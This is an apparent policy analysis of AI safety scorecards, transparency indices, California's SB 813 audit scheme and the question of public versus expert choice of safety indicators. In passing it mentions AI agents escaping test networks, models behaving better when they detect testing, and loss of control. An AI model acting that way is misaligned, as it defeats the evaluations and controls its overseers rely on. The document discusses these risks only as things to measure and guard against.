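### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Any composite index needs weights, even if its publisher never mentions them. The usual formula is

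total = (w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … )

where s is the score on each part and w is its weight. Stelling and colleagues weight their four parts equally. The table shows what happens to the top two companies if risk analysis, which covers how much risk a company will accept and how it measures that risk, counts twice.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26 | 32 |
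| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21 | 28 |
| Risk treatment | 41 | 38 |
| Risk governance | 49 | 35 |
| Total with equal weights | 34.3 | 33.3 |
| Total with risk analysis counted twice | 31.6 | 32.2 |

OpenAI takes first place even though neither company has changed its framework. Either choice of weights is defensible. Governance might deserve as much weight as risk analysis because a company needs someone with the authority to act, or risk analysis might deserve more because good governance cannot help much if nobody has decided how much risk is too much. Data about the two frameworks cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what matters.

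Adding scores also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. A company with excellent whistleblower rules and no barrier around its test network would get a middling total, even though the rules would not stop an agent from escaping. If a board wants a composite index, it should also publish the parts and show which ranks stay the same under other reasonable weights. Here, Anthropic and OpenAI would stay ahead of the other ten under any weighting of the four parts that is fairly close to equal, but Anthropic would not always be first.

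### Why the transparency average fell from 58 to 40

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many of 100 kinds of information AI companies disclose, such as the computing power they used for training. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average of 40.69. Help Net Security presented the fall as a decline in disclosure without mentioning that new companies had joined the index and that its researchers had rewritten the criteria.

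Companies new to the index account for roughly half of the 17-point fall in the average score. Four of the 13 companies in 2025 were new: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. Based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues give, these four scored about 22 on average, and the 2025 average would have been about 49 without them.

The other half is harder to explain. Some companies from 2024 were no longer in the index. Among those that stayed, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, while IBM reached 95, the highest score in the index's history. The revised list includes new questions on which companies do badly, so a company could lose points without withdrawing any information. For example, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to judge its model.

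Wan and colleagues also changed how they gathered evidence. In 2024 companies had to submit reports, and many used them to publish new information, covering an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 the researchers assembled the evidence themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. Part of the rise in 2024 may therefore have come from asking companies directly, and part of the later fall may have come from some companies not answering.

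Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Researchers could find out how common this was by scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old list. Until someone does, the best reading is that disclosure by several large companies probably fell, but by less than the headline figures indicate. The questions about computing power stayed largely the same, so they might be better than the total for tracking changes over time.

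### Rating countries without ranking them

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies similar methods to governments, assessing how ready 24 countries are to manage the risks of frontier AI. The Beijing-based organisation published the report in November 2026 with contributors from several countries, including employees of Chinese AI companies.

The framework has three levels. The lowest consists of 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. These feed into 22 second-level indicators, which the researchers group into six broad areas. Fixed rules place each country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest), on each second-level indicator. The researchers do not add up the tiers or publish country scores or rankings.

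Incident reporting is among the indicators on which countries score lowest, with only six of the 24 in the top two tiers. To reach the second-highest tier, A, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record since 2024 of an authority receiving or handling an actual incident. The last condition is useful because it separates working systems from those that exist only on paper. But a country with no incidents to handle cannot meet it, however good its system is.

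Tiers avoid numerical weights, but the rules for assigning them still contain judgements about what matters. On laws and policies, a country with one binding rule for one industry and one investigation of an AI product can reach tier A, while a country that has a comprehensive AI law but has not yet investigated anyone stays in tier B. The researchers publish the rules, so critics can see exactly where these favour enforcement.

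The framework also depends on what governments put online. A "no" means that the researchers found no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they searched, and they warn that it might still exist. Future editions could therefore show progress when a ministry has only improved its website. Like the scorecards for companies, the framework measures preparation, not whether countries in tier S suffer less harm from AI than countries in tier D.

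### A preparedness index and a pandemic

Researchers have been able to run that test on a large scale once, for pandemics. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. COVID-19 spread around the world within months, and both countries reported more deaths per person than most other rich countries.

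In an early study in *PLOS ONE*, Abbey and colleagues (2020) concluded that the index did not predict how well OECD countries responded to COVID-19. Another, by Aitken and colleagues (2020) in the *Journal of Infection*, found that it did predict the disease's burden, "but in the opposite direction", meaning that countries with higher preparedness scores tended to have a heavier burden.

That comparison was biased against the index in two ways. Countries with high scores tend to be rich and have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. The score also includes how well a country detects disease, and high-scoring countries tend to have better laboratories and death records, so they counted more of their deaths.

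These effects can be large. Suppose two countries protect their people equally well, and in both the disease kills 1 in 10,000 people under 65 and 100 in 10,000 older people. If 20 percent of the first country's population is over 65 but only 5 percent of the second's, the first will have about 21 deaths per 10,000 people and the second about 6. If the second country also records only half its deaths, its published rate will be 3, and the first country will appear to have done seven times worse.

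Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to remove both effects. They replaced reported deaths with estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from normal years. They then divided each country's figure by the number it would have had if every age group had died at a reference country's rate. In the example, this ratio would be the same for both countries. Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income and found that countries with higher index scores had lower death ratios.

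The reply gives the index only partial support. The result appeared with one set of excess-death estimates but not with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which depend more on reported deaths. Several of the researchers had worked on the index or for the organisations behind it. A 2022 study in *The Lancet* of 177 countries, which also adjusted for age, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find lower infection rates where people trusted their government and each other more.

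Preparedness may have reduced deaths, but the index seems to have been a poor guide to which countries would do well. It recorded whether a country had plans, laboratories and trained staff, but was a much weaker measure of whether leaders would use them in time or people would follow official advice.

### What this means for scores of conduct

AI scorecards have the same weakness, and researchers are less likely to discover it. A safety framework, like a pandemic plan, describes what an organisation intends to do in a crisis it has not yet faced. Researchers could test the pandemic index only because a pandemic struck almost every country at once, and after three years they still disagreed about what the results showed.

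Confounding would be at least as bad for AI. Companies with high scores may report more incidents because they look harder for them, have more users or give their agents riskier work. Better records and older populations similarly raised some countries' COVID-19 death rates. A simple comparison of scores with published incidents could therefore make the most careful company look the most dangerous.

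The small number of companies also makes it hard to test whether scores track outcomes. With 195 countries, a correlation of about 0.14 between score and outcome is enough to be statistically significant. With nine companies, it would have to be at least 0.67, so a scorecard could be moderately informative without anyone being able to show it.

Testing parts of a scorecard against frequent events that they ought to affect would be more practical. If scores for internal monitoring are valid, companies with higher scores should catch more of the violations that auditors stage, and catch them sooner. A board could check this within a year, and drop or rewrite any indicator whose scores were unrelated to the results. Until then, it should label such scores as ratings of what companies disclose and promise, and report them separately from its measures of harm.

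## Who chooses AI safety measures now, and what say the public has

Several organisations publish measures of AI safety or advise on what to measure, but none is a standing board required to maintain one set of indicators and report on it. In the summer of 2026, California considered creating something close to this but dropped the idea before the bill became law. A few projects have asked the public which AI harms matter most, but nobody had to measure the harms people chose.

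### The OECD, two annual reports and the Singapore Consensus

A group of experts wrote the OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident. It covers harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hiring system that illegally rejected women would count as an incident under this definition but not under California's SB 53, which is limited to catastrophic risks. The two definitions differ because their drafters disagreed about which harms matter, and better data would not settle that disagreement. The OECD also plans an AI Index, which would measure policy rather than harm by comparing how far countries follow its 2019 AI principles.

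Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in 2023. In it, Bengio and colleagues review published research every year and do not recommend policies. The UK AI Security Institute provides the report's secretariat and runs some of the tests it cites. Stanford University's AI Index has appeared since 2017 and takes much of its data from other organisations. Both reports cover the same subjects each year, but neither has to keep publishing the same figures.

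*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what researchers should work on next. It followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. The priorities extend well beyond catastrophes and include measuring how often AI-generated sexual abuse images occur and how they affect children, running trials of chatbots' effects on mental health, and sharing reports of serious cyber incidents. For abuse images, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacles are that companies have not adopted common standards and that users can remove many safeguards.

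The table compares these bodies with the audit scheme that California adopted in September 2026.

| | Who decides | Main source of data | Revision | Public's role | Must anyone act on the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Member governments, with expert groups | News reports for incidents, governments for policies | Incident monitor updated continuously | Business, union and civil-society advisers | No |
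| International AI Safety Report | Chair and expert writers, with advisers named by governments | Published research | Yearly, with shorter updates | Invited reviewers | No |
| Stanford's AI Index | University steering committee | Mostly other organisations | Yearly | No formal role | No |
| Singapore Consensus | Steering committee of 14 and invited contributors | Research and expert judgement | 2025 and 2026 so far | Invited civil-society groups | No |
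| California's audit scheme | A state agency and the auditors it approves | Audits that companies choose to buy | "Regularly" | Working groups | No |

### How California dropped its commission

As amended in June 2026, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) would have created a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, lists the proposed members. The governor would have appointed five: two people from AI businesses, one large and one small, an academic who studies AI safety, someone from civil society and a workers' representative. The attorney general and the president of the state accountancy board would have held the other seats. Members would have served four-year terms and reviewed the commission's standards at least once a year.

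The advocacy group Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the members, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to let it appoint two. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, when established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists. The committee suggested that the commission could leave the detailed work to specialist groups.

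The act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September gives the work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency rather than to a commission, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations".

| | June draft | Signed act |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the scheme | Seven-member commission | Government Operations Agency |
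| Who chooses the measures | The commission, through published standards | Each auditor proposes its own when it applies |
| Review | At least once a year | "Regularly" |
| Working groups | Yes | Yes, including engineers from rival AI companies and safety experts |
| Must companies have an audit? | No | No |

The second row matters most for an indicator system. Under the June draft, auditors would have used common standards. Under the act, an auditor applying for approval lists the tests and metrics it intends to use, and the agency considers them in its decision. Two approved auditors could measure the same safeguard in different ways, and nobody could combine their results into a trend. The agency could prevent this by including common measures in its criteria, but the act does not require it to.

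The act also will not produce much public information about safety. Each designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the report does not have to include its findings. The agency must report on its working groups' conclusions. It may consult consumer and labour groups, among others, "as appropriate", so it could leave them out.

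A second law, AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone in California who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws must register, according to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms. Auditors may not review their own earlier work. Their reports must describe what they found and how to fix any deficiencies, and they must keep the reports for at least ten years. If a later law gave a standing board access to those reports, the board could reconstruct several years of results, at least for companies that had chosen to have audits.

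### The executive order and the November report

Nine days after signing both bills, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order moved the deadline for publishing the auditor criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027 and directed the agency to start the registry by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law: placing auditors inside AI companies, having auditors verify the safety documents that developers file, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control.

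Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised the agency as outside experts, and the resulting report came out in mid-November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. The state could also limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This arrangement would restore the common standards that SB 813 lost and make audits compulsory.

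CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists recommendations that would improve the data. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which could serve as a leading indicator. They would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, although the shorter deadline would not have helped with the false police tip that Anthropic took 72 days to detect. The state might also assign auditors instead of letting developers choose their own.

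That last idea addresses a weakness in current auditing. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compared the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a good rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators.

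The proposed shutdown power is the only part that would require an immediate response to a measurement. Officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it, and the developer could challenge the order in court. This power suits an emergency, but it would not have helped at a plant like Davis-Besse, where warning signs built up over years without any of them looking urgent.

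The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature passes them, and neither the governor's office nor CalMatters mentions a standing board among them. A ballot measure had proposed such a board earlier in the year. The Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes the proposed board as a seven-member commission of specialists with power to regulate developers.

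### What Californians said they wanted

While the experts were working, the state published the results of a separate public consultation. Starting in May 2026, the online programme Engaged California had invited every resident to give their views on AI. According to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), three ideas had the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant suggested testing models for bias before release.

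The November report covered only catastrophic risk. CalMatters noted that it left out discrimination, job losses and children's mental health, and the governor's summary does not cover data centres' use of water or power. The experts were following the executive order, not ignoring the public. The state had asked residents about a different set of problems from the one it commissioned measures for. The experts also argued that an auditing system built for catastrophes would make it easier to test for other harms later.

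The consultation is weak evidence of what Californians as a whole want, because people chose whether to take part. A representative sample would have been better for setting priorities.

### Ranking risks two at a time

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the country's population, what mattered most to them in making AI safe. Participants chose between pairs of statements and could add their own. They gave high priority to governing AI well and to not relying too much on technology that people do not understand.

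Neither answer is ready to use as an indicator. Good governance is a means of preventing harm, and a board would probably measure it by counting laws or inspections. Excessive reliance is a harm, but specialists would first have to decide how to recognize it. They might measure how often doctors accept a wrong diagnosis from an AI system, or how well pupils write without one.

This method scores each statement by its estimated chance of beating another statement picked at random. The score depends partly on which other statements are on the list. Suppose 70 percent of people rank AI fraud above job losses, 55 percent rank fraud above AI-assisted weapons, and 60 percent rank job losses above weapons. Then someone adds a second statement about fraud that people treat exactly like the first.

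| | Score with three statements | Score after the second fraud statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI fraud | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| Job losses | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| AI-assisted weapons | 42.5 | 43.3 |

Concern about weapons moves above concern about job losses in the ranking, although nobody has changed their mind. A campaign group could cause this deliberately by submitting many versions of one concern. A board that used the method would need to merge near-duplicates before the vote and publish its rules for merging them.

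### Cremer and Whittlestone's early warning signs

*Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way for a group to agree on leading indicators. The title refers to the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous gas. The following invented example, about automated phone fraud, shows how the method works.

1. The organisers choose an event they want warning of, such as a wave of phone fraud run entirely by AI.
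2. They ask experts from different fields which milestones would probably come first. A telephone engineer might mention software that copies a voice from a few seconds of audio, and a fraud investigator might mention software that can keep up a convincing ten-minute conversation.
3. The group draws a map, with an arrow from each milestone to whatever it would make possible.
4. Milestones with several arrows leading out of them become the canaries. Copying a voice mainly helps a caller pose as a relative. Holding a conversation also helps one pose as a bank, an employer or the police, so it is the better warning sign.
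5. Governments watch for the canaries, and when one appears, they use the time before the event to involve the public in deciding what to do.

The method requires people to state why they think an indicator is leading, so others can challenge a particular arrow. It also limits how many things a board has to watch. But the map's accuracy depends on how well the group understands the subject. One of the paper's examples concerned progress towards AI as capable as people and drew on interviews with 25 experts. Its canaries included "flexible memory", the ability to store information in a form the system can reuse and update. Experts could argue for years about whether today's models have that ability, so a board would have to turn each canary into a test and set the pass mark before anyone knew the results.

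In this version, the public takes part only after experts have mapped the path. It could also help with the first step, choosing the event, because that means deciding what is worth being warned about. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from a Singapore conference on AI, suggests consulting both experts and representatives of likely victims. Its proposed warning signs include job losses, lawsuits and the spread of fake content, as well as dangerous AI abilities.

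### The case for public choice and the case for experts

The best argument for letting the public choose what to measure is that no measurement can show which harms deserve to be counted. California defines a catastrophe partly as $1 billion in damage. No test could establish whether that is worse than thousands of people finding sexual images of themselves online, or whether a board with money for one survey should study fraud or children's mental health. Experts have no special authority on these questions, and many work for the companies concerned or depend on them for access.

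There are also practical reasons to involve the public. People who live with a harm may know about it before specialists do, as the owners of hacked websites did in 2026. A list the public helped write may also be harder for a new government to abandon, though Connecticut's indicators were dropped despite its public forums.

The first argument for experts is that they are better able to judge whether a measure is valid. They are more likely than a public meeting to notice that a model can behave better when it detects that it is being tested, or that a trial with nine successes can't rule out a large effect. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, calls in its guidelines for specialists in fields from cybersecurity to mental health.

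Some tests also have to stay secret. Publishing a test of whether a model can help someone make a virus could help someone do so, and developers could train their models on the answers. But secrecy does not require giving experts the final say on everything. A board can publish a test's purpose, general method and score while keeping the questions private. SB 813 sensibly allows auditors to redact reports on their methods to protect public safety, but normally requires them to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

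Speed is another reason to let experts choose the tests. Oregon spent a year settling its first list. In 2026, AISI's 32-step attack went from unsolved to too easy for the best models in less than a year. If every new test had to go through public hearings, a board would often approve tests that models could already pass. But the harms change much more slowly than the tests, so the public could review the list of harms every few years while experts replaced tests whenever they needed to.

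### Letting the public choose the harms and experts the measures

Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group that supported SB 813, proposed a similar division of labour. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes it as wanting the state to set the desired outcomes and qualified experts to check whether AI systems achieve them. The British well-being statistics began in roughly this way.

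This division of work suits sexual deepfakes well. A representative panel could decide that images made without consent belong on the list. Specialists would then design a survey that people would answer honestly, so the panel would not need to understand sampling.

It works less well for loss of control. The public might ask for the number of times an AI system escapes human control, but someone would still have to choose between a broad and a strict definition of loss of control. That choice is partly technical and partly a judgement about how much danger people should tolerate. The same is true of deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, or how to weight the parts of an index. Experts can explain how each option would change the figures, but the public has as much right to choose as they do.

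The division can also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a panel chooses "harm to children from chatbots" and specialists find that the only reliable data are hospital admissions. They might publish that figure under the original heading, although most harmed children never go to hospital. The US objective on heat narrowed in a similar way. A board could reduce this risk by showing the panel each proposed measure, and what it leaves out, before publishing any results. If the panel rejected a measure and nobody could offer a better one, the harm would stay on the list without a figure.

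The public also can't choose well without knowing what is possible. In 2023 few people outside the field would have suggested tracking whether AI agents break out of tests. Experts should therefore brief the panel before it chooses, which gives them a lot of influence. Hearing from several experts who disagree, from victims, and from people who study everyday harms would help. The question experts are asked matters too. For the November report, the governor asked about catastrophic failures, and a panel that heard only from the people who answered him would probably have put catastrophes at the top of its list.
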